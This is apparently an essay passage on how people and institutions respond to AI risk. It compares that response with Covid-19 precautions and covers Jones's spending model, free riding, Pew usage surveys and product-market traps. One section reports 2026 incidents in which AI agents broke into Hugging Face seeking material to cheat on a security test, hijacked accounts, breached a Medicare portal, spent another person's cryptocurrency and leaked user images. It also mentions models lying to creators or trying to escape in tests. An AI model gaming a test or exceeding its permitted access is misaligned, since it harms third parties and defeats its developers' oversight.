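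In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, used Schubert's reply in a broader argument. He thought that many stories of AI disaster assumed people would pay little attention to the danger, and that events had already shown this to be wrong. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, all while AI had done relatively little harm. Barnett expected governments to adopt broad and increasingly strict rules as powerful systems spread. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

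His forecast is about regulation, so it is weak evidence about private action. Voters can demand strict rules while taking no precautions themselves. They may even become less careful once the rules exist, as some high-risk shoppers in the Stanford survey seem to have done. The record on regulation is also mixed so far. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, while California and New York have passed laws on AI safety incidents.

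### Warnings that came and went

Schubert's optimism looks weaker given how governments responded to warnings about Covid-19. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) considers a future in which AI transforms the world gradually, which she defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. A gradual change should let people learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same three advantages and that most institutions wasted them.

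Governments had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS, but they did not adapt those lessons well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while Covid-19 spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". This seemed prudent, while people who called for early action seemed to be panicking, as the students in the smoke-filled room had feared they would. Krakovna therefore expects Yudkowsky's argument to hold even if AI advances slowly.

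Her evidence comes mainly from governments. Households did better in the same weeks, cutting back before most orders took effect. But they did so mainly in March, when the virus was spreading around them, although the outbreak in China had been in the news since January. If people generally wait until a danger is close, they may handle fraud well enough but would do badly against a danger that causes no local harm until it is too late to respond.

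Krakovna was slightly more hopeful in a later comment. Governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions can get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when the warnings resemble earlier ones. If so, limited AI disasters might prepare institutions for larger ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning signs will alarm people. They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI models had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People could always find a reason to discount the evidence, such as the artificial setting of the test or the possibility that the model was only playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to treat each slightly worse case as old news.

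Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster too large to ignore might not help either, because it would probably come from a fairly weak AI and people could draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they had to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Some researchers think a laboratory accident may have started the Covid-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of that should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but such research largely continued around the world.

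Millions of people protected themselves from the virus within weeks, but hardly any of them could have made virus research safer, and no comparable private effort to do so followed. This precedent suggests that people will protect themselves without doing much to reduce a hazard at its source, but it is weaker evidence that governments will always fail to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the attacks of September 11, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that an AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one beforehand.

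### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting as agents, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the kind of warning that both sides had been arguing about. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police before learning who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after the announcement. According to Booth, the models were looking for material to help them cheat on a cybersecurity test.

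OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked the company to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The research institute METR later counted roughly 700 agents that took part over six days, whereas people had previously assumed one or two, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

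Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May 13, before the July attack. OpenAI described part of this in its public report in late August, and an independent researcher in Germany found further activity in September. He thought OpenAI might have prevented the July attack if it had caught the agents in May.

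The victims were Hugging Face, the two account holders and a few others. One was a customer of the cloud platform Modal, whose test environment the agents used in the attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Someone who used ChatGPT to plan meals had no obvious reason to feel less safe.

Another incident involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that nearly every Australian relies on. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, but the company didn't notify the responsible agency, Services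 Australia, until September 10. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

If American counties had reported Covid-19 deaths with the same delay, nobody could have used the figures for March 15 to decide whether to go out in April. Those figures would have come out on June 15, a month after Goolsbee and Syverson's original study period ended.

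Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Patients, however, had little to react to. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information or patient-level records, and avoiding the doctor would not have made anyone's data safer.

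*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and OpenAI did not discover this until September. OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public.

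The total may be far higher. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken troubling steps. That number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count.

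The incident most like a personal risk was a leak in which OpenAI's agents posted online 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. If ChatGPT has 500 million users and each image came from a different person, the chance that any one user was affected is about 1 in 9 million. Even someone who would pay $10,000 to undo such a leak should pay only about a tenth of a cent to avoid that risk. People often overestimate heavily publicised dangers, as they did with Covid-19, but they would have to overestimate this one enormously before giving up a useful product seemed worthwhile.

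These events give Yudkowsky's argument mixed support. The meaning of the Hugging Face attack was still open to dispute. Some people at OpenAI regarded it as a one-off, according to Mills, while other AI executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" to the world, according to the headline of Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, and leading AI executives publicly called for development to slow down. By then it was clearly acceptable to express alarm. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before AGI arrives, so his view is compatible with all of this, but that also makes it hard to test.

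The smoke-filled room only partly matches what happened inside OpenAI. A staff member told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while", which suggests that people had become used to them. But fear of embarrassment did not stop two employees from speaking up months before the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that they warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time.

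Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that people would draw convenient lessons from a warning shot, and some of the industry's response fits that prediction. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed a coalition to develop open-source AI for cyberdefence, and many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download. Perrigo (2026) explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that safety advocates find such models especially worrying because users can sometimes strip out the safeguards. Wider access to defensive tools may still be a sensible answer to automated attacks, so the companies did not necessarily draw the wrong lesson.

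Schubert was right that such an event would stay in people's minds longer than an oil spill. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, Australia was still releasing documents about the Medicare breach and planning AI safety legislation for 2027. But the best-documented reactions came from governments, developers (OpenAI paused some of its training) and businesses such as banks, all of which had systems to protect or the power to change the rules. Ordinary users had no nearby victim to think about and no timely count of the harm.

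Smaller AI incidents that could warn people early may stay hidden unless the developer voluntarily discloses them or someone outside the company finds the evidence. Health authorities published Covid-19 deaths regardless of who was to blame, but when an AI agent misbehaves, the company that built it often has the best records. Booth reports that the California and New York laws require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell below that threshold, and OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal it.

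## Whether one person can do anything that protects them

People frightened by something like the attack on Hugging Face still need something they can do about it. In March 2020, people frightened by Covid could stay home, which lowered their own chance of infection and slowed the epidemic. Nothing one person can do about AI works as well at both protecting them and reducing the larger dangers. Most precautions that protect the person leave those dangers unchanged, and the ones that might reduce them give the person almost no protection.

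### The options

Some people try to give up AI products altogether. Fast Company's *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution* (2025) describes a return to basic phones, high school Luddite clubs, and dating profiles on which not using AI counts as a "green flag". A chatbot company can't leak conversations that never took place, and people who do their own thinking may keep their judgement in better shape. But criminals can still use cloned voices to defraud people who have quit, and an AI system that escaped human control would be as dangerous to people who had never used one as to its daily users. If enough customers quit, developers might slow down or take more care, which could reduce the danger. But each person who quits gets only a tiny share of that benefit, as in the boycott of a polluting factory.

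Switching to another AI company has similar limits. It protects the customer's data if the new company guards it better, and it moves a little revenue to a developer that seems more careful. But the customer remains just as exposed to what the reckless developer they left might build, unlike a shopper in 2020, who could reduce their exposure to the virus by switching from a crowded store to a quiet one.

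People can also keep using AI but share less about themselves. They can remove names from documents before uploading them, refuse to let a company train on their chats, and post fewer recordings of their voice. These steps make leaks less harmful and impersonation harder, but they don't noticeably weaken AI, since developers train it on the writing of millions of people.

Securing accounts is the personal precaution most like staying home during the pandemic in 2020. Someone can turn on two-step login, agree on a code word with their family, and hang up on a caller who asks for money, then call back on a number they already know. These steps take little time or money and protect the person who takes them. They also protect other people a little, because a thief who takes over an account can use it to deceive the owner's friends.

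Stockpiling makes sense for disasters that are severe but survivable. The forum post *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* gives AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks as the main examples. It recommends a reusable respirator, which may be hard to buy once a pandemic starts, and suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations in all.

That budget can pass the private test, in which the reduction in a person's own risk has to be worth more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine two public forecasts into a 7.6% chance that an engineered germ cuts the world's population by at least a tenth before 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per decade. Suppose a household's supplies would lower one member's chance of dying in such a pandemic by one percentage point. At $10 million a life,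 they are worth:

0.01 × 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $1,000

A respirator would not help against an AI that set out to kill everyone, and according to the post, even the most luxurious bunker probably would not. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) complained that a survey about building resilience to AI seemed to assume that humans would still exist.

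Moving might get someone out of a city that depends on fragile services. Moving to another country could also help with lost wages. Todd (2024) recommends citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth that AI creates, in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*

Advice on saving conflicts. Todd expects wages to collapse and wants people to build up large savings before then. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises people in their thirties or younger to spend most dollars now rather than keep them until after 2050, because by then they may be either very rich or dead. In the discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a computer science student plans to buy shares in AI companies as insurance against losing work to AI. This could protect the student, but it also invests a little more money in the companies that create the danger.

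The advice to spend now is sensible for someone who expects a disaster, because they might not live to use their savings, but it doesn't reduce their chance of dying. If the chance of extinction were 1% a year, money saved for 25 years would have a 78% chance of being useful to its owner.

One person can try to reduce the hazard itself by donating to safety research or campaigning for laws. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* suggests starting smaller, by trying a current AI model and talking to friends and family about the risk.

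| Act | Fraud and leaked data | Pandemic or cyberattack aided by AI | Losing income to AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting AI products | Self-protective for data, neither for fraud | Hazard-reducing, very slightly | Neither | Hazard-reducing, very slightly |
| Switching provider | Self-protective if the new company guards data better | Hazard-reducing, very slightly | Neither | Hazard-reducing, very slightly |
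| Withholding data | Self-protective | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Securing accounts | Both | Self-protective in a cyberattack | Neither | Neither |
| Stockpiling | Neither | Both in a pandemic, self-protective in a cyberattack | Neither | Neither |
| Moving | Neither | Self-protective if the new place is less exposed | Self-protective if the new country shares its wealth | Neither |
| Changing savings | Neither | Neither | Self-protective | Neither |
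| Giving money | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing |
| Campaigning | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing | Hazard-reducing |

(Stockpiling counts as "both" in a pandemic because someone who avoids infection can't pass it on.)

Someone who fears loss of control can only try to lower the danger for everyone, because none of the actions in the last column would protect that person alone. Their reason to act therefore depends on how much their own contribution is worth to them.

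### What a whole society might spend

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates what everyone's combined contributions might be worth by comparing AI with the pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Jones writes, citing Goolsbee and Syverson's distancing study, that individuals responded by cutting back their economic activity so much that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think the risk of death from an AI catastrophe is at least as large, so he argues that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

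He reaches a similar answer from the value of a life. If people value their lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

To allow for that, Jones builds a model in which people spend money for some years and then either die in an AI catastrophe or live on. The chance of the catastrophe is:

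risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could remove. N is the number of people, x is what each spends, and α measures how effective the spending is. The first term is the risk that remains however much people spend. As total spending, Nx, goes up, the second term shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly.

At his baseline, the risk is 1% over a decade and half of it is removable. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would get rid of half of the removable part. If x is the share of GDP that people spend in each of the ten years, αN comes to 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93, and the formula becomes:

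risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93x)

Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

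Jones briefly notes two limitations of the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic was fairly short, and he sees little reason to think that 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. An earlier model he built with Hall and Klenow implied that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also points out that Covid-19 caused clearly identifiable deaths and that the costs of responding were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, thinks the only known way to reduce the danger is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable economically. Individuals can't bring about this slowdown on their own, the way they can buy a respirator.

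It also matters whether individuals or governments caused the 4% loss. The paper attributes it to individuals, but in an interview that Stanford's business school published the following January, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's estimate that the country lost around 4% of GDP to "lockdowns and other public health measures". That wording is Gilson's paraphrase, so Jones may not have changed his mind. But if governments caused the loss, it is weak evidence of what people will do unforced.

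Goolsbee and Syverson's results support the paper's version, since legal orders explained only 7 points of the 60-point fall in visits. Records of visits can't show whether lost output divided in the same way, but if it did, orders would account for about half a percentage point of the 4%. But most of the people who stayed away were avoiding an infection they might catch themselves.

### The same sum for one person

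Jones doesn't work out what his spending would be worth to someone who acted alone, but his numbers are enough to do it. The first dollar is the most valuable, because the cheapest risk reductions come first. In his model, its return when everyone spends it is the effectiveness of the spending, times the removable risk, times the value of the life at stake:

6.93 × 0.005 × 120 = $4.16

The 120 is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with $10 million for a 40-year-old, takes off a quarter because ten of the remaining forty years will have passed before the danger arrives, and discounts the rest slightly. (His paper uses a rougher approximation and gets 3 instead of 4.16.) The return falls as people spend more, and once spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, another dollar is no longer worth spending.

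Now suppose that one American out of 340 million spends the dollar and nobody else does. Total spending is 340 million times smaller, so the effect on the risk is too:

$4.16 ÷ 340,000,000 = $0.0000000122

Someone who gave a million dollars would get back about 1.2 cents' worth of extra safety. Dividing the million dollars among all Americans gives about 0.29 cents each, and multiplying that by 4.16 gives the same figure.

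The arithmetic is right, but $4.16 is too high, because Jones's model mixes two units of time. The 6.93 is based on spending the money in each of ten years, while the 120 is the ratio of the value of a life to one year's consumption, so the model includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In his own results, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP.

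Counting all ten years of cost divides the return by ten. The first dollar then brings each person about 42 cents if everyone spends it, and a lone donor gets about 0.12 cents for a million dollars. In slides Jones presented in August 2025, the return is also less than the amount spent. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth 0.25% × 120, or 30% of the GDP spent.

The correction changes the answer for society. At Jones's baseline, the first dollar returns only 42 cents, so a population that cared only about itself should spend nothing. The first dollar would pay for itself only if the risk were above about 2.4%, which is still below the median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. At a 5% risk, the first dollar returns $2.08, and optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The correction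 hardly matters for the lone donor, since 1.2 cents and 0.12 cents are both terrible returns on a million dollars.

The gap between society and the individual arises because Jones models the whole population as a single decision-maker, which economists call a representative agent. When this agent spends a dollar, everyone does, so nobody can free ride. If its numbers are right, the paper can therefore show what a society should want, but not what individuals will do. Jones doesn't claim otherwise. He writes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and he asks whether a tax on the chips used for AI should pay for safety research.

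In 2020, an office worker who valued two months at home at $3,000 got the full benefit of staying home, however many other people went out. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, makes this point about Covid-19 in general. She calls the benefits "appropriable", meaning that those who pay for them can keep them. For example, a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But if an AI accident could kill everyone, nobody who pays to prevent it can keep the benefit for themselves.

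Shulman and Thornley's proposal shows how strong the temptation to free ride can be even when everyone would gain from paying. Its measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. On cautious assumptions, they value the American lives saved at $646 billion. Each American would pay about $1,200 and get about $1,960 worth of safety. But if one person kept the $1,200 and the programme shrank in proportion, that person would lose less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of protection. A tax solves this problem within a country by making everyone pay.

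Countries face the same temptation. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of nations sharing the cost. Chevalier worries that other countries would free ride on American safety research, or take more risks with AI if the United States held back.

As a danger grows, someone who can't reduce it may even have less reason to prepare for the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The two results may be compatible, because the representative agent in Jones's model can remove half of the extra risk, while a risk that nobody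 can remove only makes the future less worth investing in. A person acting alone can remove almost none of the risk from AI. A selfish person who became more frightened of extinction might therefore take a long holiday rather than donate to a safety charity.

### People who act anyway

Hardly anyone would vote if people acted only when the personal benefit outweighed the effort. If one vote has a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the right result is worth $10,000 to the voter, the expected benefit of voting is about a sixtieth of a cent, which is less than the voter's time is worth. Yet more than 150 million Americans voted in 2020. Many people vote out of a sense of duty, to stand with others on their side, or to express who they are. Donors often have similar motives.

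The case for giving is considerably stronger for people who care about others. On Jones's original figure, a dollar spent on AI safety brings Americans as a group $4.16 worth of safety. Someone who valued a stranger's dollar a quarter as much as their own would think that worth giving. With the corrected figure and a 5% risk, they would have to value a stranger's dollar about half as much as their own. Counting people in other countries would lower both thresholds. Moderate concern for strangers is therefore enough, provided donors believe that the risk is real and that the money will reduce it.

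How much voluntary donations can achieve also depends on how much the precautions cost. Shulman and Thornley think that AI safety and governance might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year. Donations of $300 a year from one in a hundred Americans would cover that. But Gilson puts the minimum that Jones recommends, 1% of GDP, at more than $310 billion a year. The same donors would each have to give about $91,000 a year, which is more than the country's GDP per person. Donations could fund a field of research, but spending on Jones's scale would almost certainly need taxes.

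Public approval alone doesn't produce much funding either. Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's top priority. She estimates that actual spending makes sense only if the government values an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million figure from Jones's calculation. Her rough estimate assumes that each extra dollar buys the same amount of safety. Because this is government spending, individual free riding can't directly explain the shortfall. Chevalier suggests that voters may find such unlikely events hard to judge, and thinks this would be an even bigger problem with AI, because nobody can calculate the risk as they can for an asteroid.

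Self-expression is less dependable than conscience, because it can reward people whether or not they reduce the danger. Someone who puts "no AI" on a dating profile may get a date even if no AI company notices. Fast Company's article raises the concern that such displays turn an industry-wide problem into a matter of consumer choice, and notes that companies have begun selling products to people who hate AI. But a visible refusal may also show other worried people that they aren't alone, which could make them more willing to campaign.

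Voluntary restraint also doesn't bind people who aren't worried. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the dangers of an AI system is the most likely to release it. Even if the most conscientious customers and developers hold back, the least cautious ones can carry on, and for some dangers one of them could be enough to cause the harm. Voting and campaigning can get around this, because a law that worried people help pass also applies to those who aren't worried.

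## Why worried people keep using AI

Giving up AI does little to protect the person who gives it up, so worried people have no strong selfish reason to stop. Surveys and usage figures suggest that most of them keep using it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and about half are more concerned than excited about AI.

### Worry and use in the same people

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one every day. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, but this is unlikely to explain the rise. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have counted as a user then,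 but probably not in 2026.

Of the same adults, 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40% expected it to be bad. Most of the rest thought the good and the bad would balance out. About 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% thought its spread would make their personal information less secure.

Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a broader question between June 22 and 28. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, and most of the increase since then took place by 2023. Among adults under 30, the increase is more recent, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Both surveys ended before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so neither measures reactions to it.

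In principle, these could be two separate groups, with worried people staying away from chatbots and everyone else using them. The February figures rule that out. Suppose that all of the 51% who don't use chatbots were among the 71% who expected their information to become less secure. That would still leave:

71% − 51% = 20% of adults

At least a fifth of adults, or two in five chatbot users, therefore used AI while expecting it to make their own data less safe. At least two-thirds of users did not expect AI to be good for society. The real shares are probably larger.

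Differences by age also suggest that worry does not keep people from using AI. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, yet two-thirds of them used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

Pew also asked the non-users why they stayed away. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by concern about how companies would use their personal information (54%) and distrust of the answers (45%). Fewer said they didn't know how to use a chatbot (29%) or feared that others would judge them (3%).

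The answers about privacy, which come from about 28% of all adults, may reflect some spontaneous private precaution. But 83% of non-users gave lack of interest as at least a minor reason, and people who don't want a product lose nothing by avoiding it. A mild worry about privacy is enough to keep them away, whereas the office worker in 2020 gave up restaurants they enjoyed. None of the five reasons Pew offered was a wider danger such as loss of control, so the survey can't show how many people abstain because of such a danger.

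### ChatGPT's growth while incidents came to light

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, 1 billion in the summer and 1.2 billion on September 29, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The company had announced the billion by August 1, so ChatGPT gained the last 200 million in about two months, while news of break-ins by OpenAI's agents was spreading. Growth had been slower earlier in the year. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion in early 2026 but fell short because of growing competition.

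In the spring of 2020, as Covid spread, visits to American businesses fell by 60% in about six weeks. A reaction to AI on that scale would have cut ChatGPT's weekly users from 1 billion to 400 million, but OpenAI's count rose by 20%.

That count may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers. They counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts could therefore count as two users, as could someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody has shown that OpenAI manipulated the number.

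Double counting affects the total more than the growth rate. If one "user" in five was a duplicate in both August and September, the number of real people still rose by 20%, from 800 million to 960 million. The growth would be false only if the share of duplicates had risen sharply or OpenAI had changed what it counts. OpenAI may have done so, since it is unclear when it began to include visitors who don't log in.

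Outside estimates of ChatGPT's audience roughly match OpenAI's figures for its size, but match less well on its growth. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (June 2026). *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while the reported number of weekly users roughly tripled, which would mean that visits per user halved. Epoch AI suggests that many people may have moved from the website to the app, which the traffic data leave out.

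Even a perfect count would not show how many people would have used ChatGPT without the incidents. Goolsbee and Syverson could compare neighbouring towns with and without a stay-at-home order, but no comparable group of people was beyond the reach of the news about OpenAI. Without the incidents, ChatGPT might have gained 300 million users. But growth was much faster in August and September than in the months before, so if the incidents did put people off, something else more than offset the effect. Americans may also have cut back while people elsewhere signed up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

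Growth probably slowed in the autumn. In early December, OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion" weekly ChatGPT users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on the Chinese technology site DoNews. At the pace of August and September, the number would have reached about 1.4 billion by then. OpenAI may have repeated an old figure, and any slowdown could be due to competition rather than fear. The company also reported more than 100 million paying users, up from over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February. Many more people therefore seem to have found ChatGPT worth paying for during the year of the incidents.

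Worried people might cut back on AI and still be counted as weekly users, since a weekly user may send one message or several hundred. *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, 2026) reports that heavy daily use of AI had fallen by 31% in a year, with privacy and over-dependence among people's concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a retreat, but it is weak. The survey came from Future, which publishes the article on TechRadar, and an alternative headline for the article gives 31% as the share of people "ditching AI for real 'human interaction'", which is a very different finding. If heavy use fell by 31% because the share of heavy users dropped from 29% to 20%, for example, most heavy users would not have changed their habits. Some of the people who cut back may also have been bored rather than worried.

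OpenAI's own data point in the opposite direction. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first. However, the sample covers only people who joined between October 2025 and May 2026, so it can't show whether long-standing users had lost interest. It also leaves out those who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and it stops at the end of May, before the public knew about the incidents.

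### Using a product one would rather nobody used

The simplest explanation is that people find chatbots useful and gain almost nothing by quitting. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Suppose ChatGPT saves someone an hour a month, which they value at $20. Avoiding the leak of users' images was worth about a tenth of a cent. On the private test, they should keep using ChatGPT, no matter how much they disapprove of OpenAI's carelessness.

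Usefulness alone doesn't explain why someone would use a product and also wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They call it a product market trap, in which people feel they must use something because others do. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes the experiment in detail.

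More than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would need to turn off an app for four weeks. The experimenters had told them that they might later receive a real offer of a random amount, and that it would come only if their answers suggested they would accept it. Students who exaggerated could therefore miss out on money they wanted. The experimenters then changed what other students would do. The averages among people who used each app were:

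| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when the experimenters also ask other participants on campus to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants on campus quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

We can use the TikTok figures to see how the trap works. Set the average user's well-being without TikTok on campus at zero. Since they would pay $24 to get rid of it for everyone, using it along with everyone else leaves them at −$24. They would also need $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it leaves them at:

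−$24 − $55 = −$79

Using TikTok is the better choice once everyone else is on it, even though the average user would be better off if it didn't exist. A company that looked only at the $55 would conclude that its customers were very happy with the product.

Students who didn't use the apps disliked them even more. When Bursztyn and colleagues included them, the average payment for a campus-wide shutdown rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wished they could switch the app off for everyone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, a navigation app included for comparison.

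The result may not extend to a permanent ban. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app when asked about a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. College students probably also care more than most people about what their friends post.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of AI with parents, who might fear that their children will fall behind at school. In the two main experiments of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, they asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much each would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would actually receive either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on their answers.

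The price rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers, so going from 20% to 80% added about $11, an increase of more than 60%. In follow-up experiments, parents who learned that more teenagers used AI did not rate its quality significantly higher or become less willing to ban it. This counts against the explanation that parents took other people's use as a sign that AI was good.

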